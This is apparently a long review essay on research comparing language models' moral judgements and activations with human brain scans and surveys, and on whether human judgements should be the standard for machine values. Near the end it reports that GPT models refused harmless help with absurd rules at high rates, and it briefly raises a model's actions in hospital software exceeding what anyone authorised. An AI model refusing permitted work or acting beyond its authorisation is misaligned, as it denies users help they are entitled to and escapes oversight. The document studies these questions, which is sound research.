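But the transformers' low score may partly reflect what the scans measured, and the study does not show that transformers misunderstand such sentences. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate how similar the sentences in each group were in meaning, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.84. People's own ratings had almost no correlation with the brain distances on these pairs, so the scans were a poor measure of similarity in meaning.

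### Training models on moral brain scans

Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) describe *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* as the first work to compute brain scores for moral reasoning. They used the public scans of people judging intentional and accidental violations, and tested BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. These models date from 2021 or earlier and have 108 million to 864 million parameters. The largest is about a hundredth the size of many current open models. All three are encoders, which classify text well but do not write replies as a chatbot does.

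The researchers wanted to know whether training on brain data would make a model more brain-like and better at moral questions. They added an output layer with 1,024 outputs, one for each region in a standard map of the brain, and trained the model to make these outputs match the scans. They also trained a second output layer to answer questions from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgements. Some models were trained on both tasks at once and others on one task after the other. The table gives the average brain scores.

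| Additional training | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | DeBERTa-v2-xlarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.217 | 0.173 | 0.271 |
| ETHICS only | – | 0.145 | 0.266 |
| ETHICS and scans together | 0.213 | 0.156 | 0.273 |
| ETHICS, then scans | – | 0.144 | 0.264 |
| Scans, then ETHICS | – | – | 0.237 |

The only increase was from 0.271 to 0.273, which is negligible when the standard deviation of the scores is about 0.1. A correlation of 0.27 means the predictions accounted for only about 7% of the variation in brain activity.

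Training on scans did not reliably improve the models' moral answers either. On the ordinary ETHICS test, RoBERTa averaged 80.6% with the scans and 79.0% without them, while DeBERTa averaged 52.9% with them and 64.1% without. Accuracy varied greatly from run to run, and some of these averages come from only three or four runs, so neither difference is good evidence that the scans helped or hurt.

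The comparison between brain regions is more informative. Karpov and colleagues separately analysed areas that earlier research had linked to moral reasoning, theory of mind, language and vision. They included vision as a control because they did not expect training to raise scores there. The models predicted activity in the other areas no better than in the visual ones.

Visual areas of the brain respond to how much text is on the screen, and a model's activations also vary with the length of a text. A model can therefore predict some visual activity without representing anything moral. If it predicts activity in the moral areas no better, superficial features such as length could explain those scores too. Fodor and colleagues found that, in most of the brain regions they examined, pairs of long sentences produced similar activity whatever the sentences meant.

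These results leave open whether brain data can improve a model's moral judgement. In a less formal account, *Inducing human-like biases in moral reasoning LMs*, the team calls the project "inconclusive" and describes several problems with the data. The scanner took one image every two seconds, which made it hard to match brain activity to the text a person was reading. The team also had difficulty finding the right temporoparietal junction (RTPJ), where Koster-Hale and colleagues had decoded intent, on its map of 1,024 regions. The main brain scores used a single image from near the end of each story, so they left out most of the recording.

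### A reported match with the posterior cingulate cortex

A later preprint, *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* (Karami, Zandi and Hatami, 2025), reports a much closer match. The researchers decoded the moral foundations from models' activations, most accurately in the middle layers. In RSA, those layers aligned most strongly with the posterior cingulate cortex, towards the back of the brain's inner surface. The same layers also predicted how wrong people judged acts to be. The researchers conclude that people and models have "a shared computational substrate for moral evaluation".

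The preprint's abstract describes the models only as "several mid-sized LLMs". It does not give the number of people scanned or mention any control for wording. Sciety, a website that collects public reviews of preprints, lists no reviews of it. The result needs more support before anyone relies on it, and even if it is confirmed, the preprint's conclusion is too strong.

A study that uses only moral stories cannot separate a response to moral content from a response to meaning in general. The posterior cingulate cortex also responds to sentences with no moral content. Fodor and colleagues found that activity there matched computer models of meaning for sentences about cameramen and equipment. Moral content may still matter in this part of the brain, since Wasserman and colleagues found that patterns for physical and psychological harm converged in the adjacent precuneus.

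The middle layers often predict brain activity best when people read ordinary text too, as in the studies of Centaur and *Harry Potter* below, so they are not specific to morality either. A layer that predicts both brain activity and wrongness ratings may also do so with different information. For example, it might predict the ratings from the severity of the harm and the brain activity from the topic of the story.

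Choosing the best-matching brain region and model layer after seeing the results would exaggerate the match. With 100 brain regions and 32 layers, there are 3,200 possible comparisons, and about 160 of them would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the region and layer using data from one group of people and testing the match on another group.

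### Centaur and its critics

Karpov's team saw no gain from training models on brain scans. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) reported a gain for Centaur, the version of Llama 3.1 trained only on behaviour in psychology experiments.

The researchers first used scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in a learning task. Each trial had two stages, and people had to learn which choices led to rewards. For every person and brain region, the researchers fitted a regression to two blocks of scans and used it to predict a third. Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than the original Llama's did at every layer they examined.

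In the second analysis, five people read 1,000 six-word sentences unrelated to Centaur's training. Centaur's advantage over Llama was only 0.007 when the researchers pooled the layers (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), and it was not significant at any single layer. This analysis mainly shows that the extra training did not make the model worse at predicting brain activity. The researchers also included a network with the same structure but random weights, which shows how much of a score could come from structure alone.

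Neither set of scans involved moral judgements. The gain in the learning task may have arisen simply because a person's choices and rewards affect their brain activity, so a model that predicts choices better should carry more of the relevant information. Training on moral verdicts might work in the same way, but there is no sign of this in Karpov's results, where RoBERTa's brain score fell from 0.173 to 0.145 after training on ETHICS alone.

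Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object to treating Centaur as a model of how people think. They call this the "ascription fallacy": inferring that a system works as people do because it produces the same results. Aeroplanes and birds both fly, but by different mechanisms. They repeated the analyses of the learning task with other language models that had not been trained on it and received only information about its structure. Some of these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and models without task-specific training also aligned closely with the scans.

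They are right that a good prediction does not establish a shared mechanism. Their new results are less decisive, because the other systems were also language models, which could all align with the brain because they share some feature with it. A system that clearly worked differently, such as a table of past choices and rewards, would make a better test. If the table predicted the scans as well as Centaur did, there would be little reason to attribute Centaur's score to human-like processing.

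Their results are also consistent with the narrower claim by Binz and colleagues that Centaur predicts brain activity better than the model it came from. Extra training can improve a model's score even if other models score similarly without it.

### Social and emotional content

Moral stories involve feelings, intentions and relationships. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that older language models predicted brain responses to this kind of content poorly. The researchers recorded brain activity with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields that active neurons produce. MEG is much faster than fMRI, so they could study the response to each word.

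Eight people read a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, one word every half second. The researchers used activations from GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, to predict the brain's response to each of the 5,176 words. They then took the 100 sentences with the largest prediction errors and the 100 with the smallest, and had other language models propose and check descriptions of how the two sets differed. The best-supported descriptions concerned social and emotional content and knowledge of the physical world. The researchers found similar themes when a ninth person listened to stories.

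Zhou and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 made poor predictions because it did not understand social situations. But tense scenes may also excite readers, which would change their brain activity in ways that a model might not predict even if it understood the text well. To test their explanation, the researchers trained GPT-2 on questions about people's feelings and motives. Its predictions then improved during the period when the brain was processing each word, and between 200 and 275 milliseconds after a word appeared, they improved more for social words than for others. This supports the researchers' explanation for at least some of the poor predictions.

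Their results suggest that a brain score from ordinary text may not carry over to moral stories, though they don't show how well current models would do. They also suggest that Karpov's negative result may have had more to do with the data than with the idea, because GPT-2 had thousands of separately timed responses to learn to predict, while Karpov's team had a few slow images for each story.

### Information a model contains but does not use

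A regression can find information in a model's activations even if the model makes no use of it. Suppose a model's approval of an act depends on its activity $h$ along a direction $g$, so that the approval score is $g \cdot h$. Another direction, $f$, records whether the story describes the act sympathetically. Strengthening the sympathetic framing by an amount $\alpha$ changes the approval score to

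$$g \cdot (h + \alpha f) = g \cdot h + \alpha\,(g \cdot f)$$

If $f$ and $g$ are at right angles, $g \cdot f$ is zero and the framing has no effect on the verdict. A researcher could still decode the framing perfectly by measuring $f \cdot h$.

In *Decoded but Unused*, a submission to a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied Gemma-3-4B, a small model from 2025. They could decode moral framing in the base model, but it had no causal effect on the model's judgement. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the same information did affect the judgement. The alignment between the framing and judgement directions was then 8.4 times as large as in the base model.

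A ratio can make a small effect look large, because a rise in alignment from 0.01 to 0.084 is also an 8.4-fold increase. *Shingeki no Features*, a related project on the same model, gives another reason for caution. It presented 40 dilemmas from the manga *Attack on Titan* in sympathetic, condemning and abstract versions. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, identified the framing with up to 80% accuracy. But moving the activations along the average framing direction reproduced less than 5% of the difference in judgement, so most of the effect must have depended on something else in the model.

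A serious problem for brain comparisons is that a model can contain information without using it. A base model and its post-trained version could get the same brain score because both contain information about framing, even if framing affects the verdict in only one of them. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its activity and see whether its answers change.

Decodability is also a matter of degree. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) tried to reconstruct how people had categorised texts on ten moral dimensions. The best result, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, explained 26% of the variation (34% for care and harm, the easiest foundation). A probe can identify the main moral foundation in a story much more easily than it can recover the full pattern of human judgements.

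### Changing a model's activity

In their study of moral foundations, Yu and colleagues tested causation by adding a direction to the model's activity as it answered questions,

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the direction for a foundation such as loyalty and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. They then measured the model's answers to the MFQ-2, the revised moral foundations questionnaire. A positive push raised the score for the chosen foundation and a negative push lowered it. The relationship was close to a straight line in 68 of the 70 combinations of 14 models and five foundations.

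The researchers chose each model's layer by how regularly the model's answers responded to the push, so the figure of 68 out of 70 partly reflects that choice. It still shows that such a layer nearly always exists.

Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Some features for care responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. In 17 of 20 cases, adding only the ten features closest to a foundation's direction changed the model's answers at least as much as adding the whole direction.

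Pushing the models along the directions for loyalty, authority and sanctity changed their answers to moral questionnaires and also made their political answers more conservative. In people, too, conservatives tend to score higher on these foundations. The researchers regard this as evidence that moral and political views share an underlying structure. However, a direction that made a model write like a conservative would produce the same pattern.

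Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, addressed this kind of ambiguity with better controls. They wrote pairs of phrases in which one was better than the other, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. Some pairs differed morally, while others differed in prudence, manners, artistic quality or the strength of evidence. Five people who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227 on which the ratings agreed well enough.

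They then studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They copied a head's output from one version of a phrase into the other and measured how much the model's answer changed. In each of 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, they identified the ten heads most important for moral answers. These heads were just as important for other norms. The ratio of their share of the total effect on moral pairs to their share on the other normative pairs was 1.00 when the prompt included the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not.

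The heads mattered for moral judgement. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing them reduced the difference between the model's answers to acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by only 1 to 3%. But the models used the same mechanisms to judge a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut. Many features that looked moral mostly detected the word "morally". The models represented moral pairs as a separate category, but in the eight models tested, removing that information generally weakened moral verdicts by only a few per cent.

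The ten heads would have looked like a moral circuit without the phrases about manners and prudence. Brain researchers faced the same difficulty with regions that respond to both moral stories and other stories about people. If activity in these heads matched activity in such a region, both might be responding to good and bad outcomes of any kind.

Studies of how models represent moral theories suggest similar caution about applying dual-process theory to them. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) identified two separate directions in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. One distinguished reasoning about rules from reasoning about consequences, and the other distinguished approval from disapproval. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* found that in 13 open models the directions for different ethical theories could partly substitute for one another in producing a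 verdict. The models represented which theory was involved but used a largely shared signal to endorse or reject an act, whereas dual-process theory describes two processes in conflict. This is a reason not to match reasoning about rules to brain regions for emotion, or reasoning about consequences to regions for control.

### Controls for a convincing comparison

A convincing study of moral judgement would have to rule out simpler explanations for a match. For a match with the RTPJ, the study would need to include non-moral stories with the same kind of false belief, such as one about a person who mistakes a train to Leeds for a train to York.

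The researchers would also need to measure how well simple features predict the same scans. These include each story's length, the average of its word vectors and the activations of an untrained network. Fodor and colleagues cite studies in which even untrained networks achieved high scores. If word-level features explain 8% of the variation in held-out brain activity, and adding the language model's activations raises this to 10%, only the extra two percentage points could be evidence of anything beyond the words.

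Comparing a model's scores with those in control regions requires a noise ceiling for each region, because some signals are cleaner than others. If a model scores 0.20 in the RTPJ, where the ceiling is 0.40, and 0.27 in visual cortex, where the ceiling is 0.80, its raw score is higher in visual cortex. But it reaches 50% of the ceiling in the RTPJ and 34% in visual cortex. Karpov's study reported no noise ceilings, so differences between them could have hidden a better match in the moral regions.

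The stories should be new to the model, unlike those from Koster-Hale and colleagues' 2013 study, and cover topics not in the regression's training set. New stories need new scans, which are expensive, but researchers could first test the stories on models and discard any in which a word-level program can identify intent.

Finally, the researchers would need to intervene in the model, for example by removing the direction that carries information about intent. They could then check whether the model's brain score in the RTPJ falls and whether the model judges attempted harms more leniently, as people did when Young and colleagues disrupted the RTPJ with magnetic pulses. Removing a random direction of the same size should have neither effect. If the brain score fell but the verdicts stayed the same, the model would contain the information that matched the brain without using it to judge.

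## Should human psychology be the standard for machine values?

A model could match people on trolley verdicts, trust games and brain scans and still have poor values, if the people it resembled judged badly. Anyone who uses human answers as a standard for machine values therefore needs a reason to think that resemblance is good. The most plausible reason is this argument:

1. No agreed list of moral truths exists to test a model against.
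2. People's considered judgements are the best available evidence of what is right.
3. A model's agreement with those judgements is therefore evidence that it judges well.

The philosopher John Rawls used the term "considered judgements" for, roughly, the judgements people make when they are calm, know the facts and have nothing to gain from the answer. For the argument to work, these judgements only have to be a better guide than anything else researchers could use, even if they are sometimes wrong.

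### No answer key

*Position* (2026), a paper on gaps in tests of moral reasoning, supports the first premise. Researchers can use established datasets and questionnaires to study what people believe, but they have nothing similar for testing what is right. Each new benchmark uses its own norms, which makes results hard to compare.

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviews 69 papers that tested the ethical competence of language models. Fifty-two of them compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as answers from crowdworkers or experts. Snoswell and colleagues doubt that any such standard can serve as ground truth, because reasonable people disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity.

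They rightly make an exception for extreme cases. Evaluators can mark a model down for recommending torture as entertainment without surveying people first. A human standard would be most useful on contested questions, but people give conflicting answers to those.

Combining the answers creates another problem. Snoswell and colleagues cite List and Pettit's work on how a group's combined judgements can be inconsistent even if each member's are not. Suppose three people agree that a hospital may override a patient's refusal of treatment if and only if he cannot decide for himself and the treatment would save his life.

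| | Unable to decide? | Would save his life? | May the hospital override him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A model that matched the majority on every question would accept both conditions but deny the conclusion that follows from them. Researchers could avoid this contradiction by polling people only on the conditions or only on the conclusion, but the two polls would lead to opposite answers about the patient, and the survey results provide no basis for choosing between them.

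### What agreement is worth

The value of agreement depends on how often people are right. Suppose the majority is right on 80 of 100 two-option dilemmas, and a model agrees with the majority on 90. If all ten disagreements fall on cases where the majority is wrong, the model is right 90 times. If they all fall on cases where the majority is right, it is right only 70 times. In general, if $q$ is the majority's accuracy, $a$ is the rate of agreement and the two add up to at least 1, the model's accuracy lies between

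$$a + q - 1 \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - |a - q|$$

If a model agrees with the majority 90% of the time, its accuracy is between 85% and 95% when the majority is right 95% of the time, but between 50% and 70% when the majority is right 60% of the time.

A model's agreement with people is good evidence of sound moral judgement only where people judge reliably. At some point, more agreement also stops being a sensible target. If the majority is right on only 80 of the dilemmas in a test, a model that always agreed with the majority would also be right on only 80. A perfect judge would agree with the majority on just those 80, so a researcher who ranked the two by agreement would place the perfect judge below the model.

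Nobody can measure $q$ directly without the missing list. But the second premise is much more plausible for some kinds of question than for others.

### From what people think to what is right

One objection is that records of what people choose cannot settle what they ought to choose, because the two are logically distinct. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies this to models trained on human preferences. A preference for one answer over another may reflect a deep moral commitment, a passing whim, a wish to conform, a misunderstanding or an attempt to influence the system, and the paper argues that no amount of behavioural data can show which.

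More data would reduce the ambiguity. Asking the same person again a month later would expose many whims, and a comprehension check would expose many misunderstandings. But data cannot establish that what people sincerely believe after careful thought is right.

Defenders of the human standard can reply that they openly assume considered judgements are generally reliable, as scientists assume eyesight is, and use surveys only to find out what those judgements are. *The Specification Trap* discusses a similar reply, in which developers assume a moral framework and estimate its parameters from data, and argues that this moves the gap without crossing it.

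The fact that people judge something to be right does not logically imply that it is, but every rival standard has the same gap. Expert agreement and consistency among judgements don't imply it either. The objection is therefore a reason to state the assumption that people judge correctly for each kind of question, not a reason to prefer another standard. That assumption is easy to accept when people condemn humiliating an old man, but hard to accept when they prefer to save an executive.

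### Quick answers and considered ones

Much of the human data in this field does not record considered judgements. The Moral Machine collected choices in an online game, and Reddit verdicts depend on votes for comments. When Bigman and Gray added a neutral option, they found that many people who picked between two victims would have preferred not to choose. Even if the second premise is true, it does not apply to answers like these.

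Quick answers could still be useful if reflection rarely changed them. Researchers can test this by giving people time, the relevant facts and the best arguments on each side, then letting them revise their answers. *Position* cites work by Keswani and colleagues (2025) showing that human judgements vary over time, which makes a single round of answers an unstable reference point.

People with settled views can still give inconsistent answers. If everyone has a settled view on a two-option question but reports it only 85% of the time, about a quarter of people will give different answers in two sessions. Repeating the question several times would reveal the settled view in most cases. But a lasting change after someone hears a new argument suggests that the first answer was not a considered one.

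More time to reflect may improve people's moral judgements, or it may only lead them to defend their original ones at greater length. In the study by Hauser and colleagues, people who tried to explain their verdicts often gave reasons that did not account for those verdicts. People who can change their minds when an argument counts against them provide better evidence than people who have only spent longer thinking.

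### Errors that nobody wants to copy

Human judgements also contain mistakes. When a car must hit someone, people prefer to spare those of high status, and they object more to pushing a man by hand than to dropping him through a trap door. A model trained to match these answers exactly would learn the mistakes too, and learning them would raise its score for agreement with people.

The best reply is that people recognise these mistakes through other human judgements. Someone who spares the executive may also believe that every life counts equally. Most people who noticed the conflict would probably keep the principle and give up the preference. People can therefore correct their judgements without an outside standard.

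This reply saves the second premise but changes the standard from the judgements a survey records to a corrected set of them. A model that matched the corrected set would disagree with the survey wherever people had erred. Somebody also has to make the corrections, and a developer could be tempted to label any inconvenient human judgement an error. A fair safeguard is to count a judgement as an error only if the people who made it would withdraw it once they understood the conflict. Many people would then withdraw a preference for executives, but far fewer would withdraw the view that killing is worse than letting someone die.

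### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Agreement can also mislead when a model reaches acceptable answers through poor reasoning. Moral performance is giving acceptable moral answers, while moral competence is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. This distinction is central to a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities. UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, describes the paper through an interview with co-author Joshua May, a philosopher at the university.

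Haas and colleagues identify several obstacles to testing competence. Models are trained on the standard moral tests and the commentary on them, so they may repeat an answer from that material or give the one people are likely to want. Haas and colleagues propose using new questions that would mislead a system relying on resemblance to familiar cases. One example involves artificial insemination and a very unusual family relationship, which such a system might presumably mistake for incest.

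Another obstacle is brittleness. Some models gave opposite answers to identical questions when the format changed from multiple choice to a brief open-ended reply.

A third is that moral relevance depends on context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable when planning a surprise party, while lying on a Monday is no better than lying on a Tuesday. The researchers want each test question to have many details that an experimenter can replace, some of them morally relevant and others not. These invented results show what such a test would add:

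| | Matches people on the original cases | Verdict changes after a relevant edit | Verdict changes after an irrelevant edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90% | 85% | 5% |
| Model Y | 90% | 45% | 40% |

Model Y's answers change almost as often when the weekday changes as when the motive changes, so its 90% score is a poor guide to how it would judge a new case. An ordinary comparison doesn't detect this problem, and the two models look equally good in it.

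When a system faces a small, fixed range of cases, developers can test nearly all of them, and a sceptic could fairly say that a patient who receives the right kidney has no reason to care how the program chose it. This objection is weaker for a general assistant, which will meet situations that nobody thought to test. May and his co-authors argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale. On this argument, reasons matter because they help to predict answers, so researchers can use the test without deciding whether a model "really" understands morality.

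The last obstacle is that morality varies across domains and cultures, and better test questions would not change that. An edit to a question that matters morally in one setting may not matter in another. Haas and colleagues think testing may ultimately require a global initiative to develop evaluations for particular cultures.

May told UAB Reporter that he does not think current systems are morally competent, though future ones might be. Zhu and Lazar accept that the relation between performance and competence raises deep questions, but think recent papers have overstated the empirical evidence that models reason badly. The dispute over expert checklists shows how much such evidence can depend on the task a model receives.

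Snoswell and colleagues instead divide competence into understanding moral reasons and shaping one's behaviour accordingly, and claim that current models understand far more than they act on. Haas's test could show that a model responds to the right considerations in its verdicts, but it could still ignore them when it controls a computer. Snoswell and colleagues also report that none of the 69 papers examined whether a model's justifications were the real basis of its verdicts.

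### Human-like activity inside a model

Brain comparisons look past the verdict, but they don't settle the worry about wrong reasons, because similar internal activity is not sufficient for good values. People who cheat their friends have human brains too. The right temporoparietal junction carries information about other people's intentions, which a swindler needs as much as a judge does. People who disagree about the footbridge dilemma also all have human brains, so similarity to human brains in general cannot show which of them to follow.

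A match with human brain activity does not seem necessary either. A model could notice that a plan depends on deceiving a frightened old woman, give that fact its proper weight and refuse to help, even if its internal activity did not predict activity in anyone's brain. Whether a system without feelings can judge morally is a separate dispute. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar asks whether such a system would be a counterexample to sentimentalism, the family of theories that base moral judgement on feeling, and whether these theories would gain support if a model's moral judgements turned out to involve functional equivalents of emotions. Even a sentimentalist would require only something that functioned like an emotion, not a match with the blood-oxygen signals in a brain scan.

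A more modest defence of brain comparisons is that similarity could help predict how a model will behave in untested cases. A model that represented accidents and intentions as people do might apply that distinction to new situations as people would, but it would then repeat human errors too. Researchers can also test the prediction more directly, by giving the model new cases or by altering its activity and checking whether its verdicts change.

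### What people expect of a model that acts for them

Even if people's considered judgements about their own conduct were flawless, they might be the wrong standard for an AI system, because its position is different. A person may give half of their own money to a stranger, but an assistant that plays a trust game for its user is closer to an accountant, who may not do the same with a client's money.

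In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) tested whether people apply different norms to models that act for someone else. Participants rated each possible action on a four-point scale from very inappropriate (−1) to very appropriate (1). They earned extra money if their rating matched the most common one in their group, so the ratings measure what people believe others find appropriate.

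The first experiment used a dictator game with £10 to divide and no tripling. A representative sample of 1,153 people in the UK rated all 11 splits. For half of the participants the dictator was a person, and for the rest it was a language model to which a person had delegated the decision.

The second experiment, with 1,505 people in the US, used the ultimatum game, where rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing. Participants rated how appropriate it was to reject each offer when both players were people, when a model made the offer for someone, and when a model responded for someone. The table shows how much the ratings changed when a model replaced a person.

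| Amount for the other player, out of 10 | Model divides the money | Person rejects a model's offer | Model rejects a person's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| 2 | −0.17 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| 4 | −0.21 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| 5 | −0.20 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 7 | −0.10 | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.17 | −0.01 |

Participants rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice in the dictator game for both people and models. But they rated eight of the 11 splits, from £0 to £7, as less appropriate when a model made them. The largest drop was about a third of a step on the rating scale.

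Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that models should not be ungenerous when they decide alone. Their conclusion fits only part of the pattern, because the equal split lost as much approval as the £4 split did. Participants may have disliked the delegation itself, however the model split the money.

In the ultimatum game, participants considered rejecting a model's offer more appropriate than rejecting a person's only when the offer was more than half. The abstract omits this restriction. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people object to a model being unfair to the person it represents. But if a model offers 8 out of 10, rejecting the offer leaves that person even worse off, because it costs them the remaining 2. Participants may have regarded such an offer as a malfunction that nobody should profit from, or just as odd.

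The study found no significant difference in acceptability when a model rejected offers on someone's behalf, but this does not show that people find it equally acceptable. For offers of 0 and 2, ratings were slightly lower for a model, and these differences became clearly non-significant only after correcting for testing 11 offers at once.

Norms also differ from behaviour. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people were less likely to reject a generous offer from an AI than from a person, the opposite of what these ratings would suggest. Both samples came from rich Western countries, and neither experiment used the trust game.

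The study supports the claim that an assistant's role can change what people expect of it. It does not show that these expectations are right, since people could share a prejudice against machines. Defenders of the human standard can also accept the result, because expectations about assistants are human judgements too. They should, however, ask people what an assistant should do with its user's money, rather than what they would do with their own.

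### Other standards

The objections about quick answers and copied errors are both reasons to consider reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method of revising judgements and principles until they fit together. A person starts with judgements about cases, looks for principles that explain them, and gives up whichever is less convincing when the two conflict. *Limitations of Computational Morality* says one advantage of this method is that people can use it without first adopting a moral theory. The paper also calls attempts to base computational ethics on the method misguided unless they come with a clear understanding of ethical practice and the concepts involved.

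Lazar uses reflective equilibrium to decide what to expect of a model. On this view, a model need not stick rigidly to its earlier judgements, but it should treat an apparent contradiction as a reason to reconsider. But careful people can reach different equilibria, and someone with terrible starting judgements might reach a coherent but terrible one. An assistant that gives way whenever a user objects could also look reflective.

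Expert judgement at least comes from people who have thought about the questions for a long time. The comparison of GPT-4o with the advice column "The Ethicist" is poor evidence for or against using it as the standard. According to Scientific American, 900 people recruited online rated the model's advice against that of the column's author, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The raters' preference shows that the model did better only if public approval is the standard, in which case Appiah's expertise is irrelevant.

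Experts also follow rival moral theories. *Position* recommends datasets that link each theory to its principles and patterns of reasoning. With these, researchers could check whether a model applies utilitarianism or contractualism correctly, which is a clearer task than checking whether its judgements are right. They would still have to decide which theory the model should apply.

Using the full distribution of human views as the standard avoids having to choose one view as correct. This is the right standard for a model that simulates a survey or tells a user how opinion divides, but a doubtful one for a model that makes decisions, because matching the distribution could require the model to treat identical patients differently. If 30% of a population held a cruel view, the model would also have to express that view 30% of the time to get a perfect score.

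Snoswell and colleagues prefer to ask whether a model is reasonable. On their account, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. They argue that people can cooperate with such an agent even when they disagree with it, because they can predict how it will respond to reasons. Their survey found 28 papers that measured consistency and ten that assessed whether verdicts were reasonable, although they later describe the latter criterion as "still untouched".

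Lazar's post describes two ways to test parts of this standard. In one, Lazar's group wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each offering more of something valuable than the one before, such as a larger number of people helped. They compared every statement with 30 unrelated alternatives. A coherent model should choose a statement more often as it moves up the ladder. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, and GLM 4.5 Base, a base model, scored 10%. (Lazar describes the score as a rate of violations but treats higher scores as better, so it is presumably the share of comparisons without one.)

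In the other, models listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 generated cases, with and without distracting material. The lists changed little, except those of a very small model. This suggests that newer models cope better with irrelevant detail than those in the 2025 experiment by Kilov and colleagues. But the test compares each model's list with its own earlier list, so a model that missed the same fact both times would still pass.

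Consistency is not enough by itself, since someone can consistently favour the rich. The standard must also specify which features of a case matter, and that has to come from people. This still requires less agreement among people than the original human standard does. Nearly all people who disagree about the footbridge dilemma will agree that the number of deaths is relevant and the day of the week is not.

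Publicly agreed rules have a different advantage. People can read them, contest them and hold someone responsible for breaking them. The German commission's ban on weighing victims by their personal characteristics is one example. Few such rules exist for AI assistants, and much of what governs them comes from companies. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts about its Claude models, uses the term "moral compression" for turning disputed moral ideas into a principle, label or score that developers can train on. Aims such as being "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" can conflict in a single case, and the words can mean different things to different groups, so whoever writes the principles decides questions on which the public still disagrees.

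Applying rules also takes judgement. Lazar reports tests in which users wanted help getting around unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules in ways that would harm nobody. The GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved to be followed. Grok mostly helped in both cases, even with obviously harmful requests. Claude and Gemini models were better at telling which rules deserved to be followed, though they too defended some bad ones. Scoring models only on whether they upheld the rules would have put the GPT models first.

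### Scoring a model with less omission bias than people

These standards can rank the same model quite differently. Suppose a model shows less omission bias than people do, although the models in the study by Cheung and colleagues mostly showed more. The invented figures below give the share of answers that favour the better outcome. In the first pair of cases, a person needs help that would harm nobody. In the second pair, either one person or five will die.

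| How the better outcome comes about | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| By an action that harms nobody | 70% | 88% |
| By carrying on as before | 90% | 90% |
| By killing one person to save five | 40% | 75% |
| By letting one person die, when saving them would kill five | 95% | 95% |

The difference between acting and not acting is 20 points in the first pair and 55 in the second for people, compared with 2 and 20 for the model. Using people's answers as the standard would lower the model's score in both pairs. Its answers differ from people's by about 13 points on average, and it gives the minority human answer on killing one to save five. Comparing the full distribution of answers gives the same result here, because each question has only two answers. But the model would do well if the task were to report that 40% of people would kill the one.

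Reflective equilibrium has different implications for the two pairs. Few people would defend refusing harmless help once they noticed that they had refused only because it required an action, so the model's 88% is probably closer to what they would accept after reflection than 70% is. Killing is a harder case because most people in the study by Cushman and colleagues could cite the difference between acting and not acting when they explained their verdicts. People can examine a principle they can state, and many might keep this one. If they did, the model would be worse than the average person on killing and better on harmless help.

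A panel of experts would probably agree about the harmless cases and disagree about the others. Utilitarians would consider 75% too low, and philosophers who think killing is worse than letting die would consider it too high. If the experts graded arguments instead of verdicts, both groups could give the model a good mark for explaining the distinction between killing and letting die and why it does or doesn't apply.

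The table does not contain enough data to test whether a model is consistent and responds to relevant reasons. A model that answered at random would choose the better outcome half the time in every row, and so would show no omission bias. The researcher would need to check that the model keeps its verdicts when "yes" and "no" swap places, and that it is less willing to kill one person to save two than to save five. If it passed both checks, its weak omission bias would look like a moral position rather than an accident, and the standard would allow that position if it fell within the acceptable range.

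Judged by public rules, the model would do worst in the third row, since legal systems generally treat killing far more seriously than failing to rescue a stranger. These rules usually don't cover everyday help. The model's role also matters. A model that puts little weight on the difference between acting and not acting may be useful to someone who asks for advice. It is riskier if it controls a hospital's software, where it may misread the situation and its actions may go beyond what anyone authorised. A sensible rule for that job might require more caution before acting than people show, even if the model's judgement about the dilemma were better than theirs.
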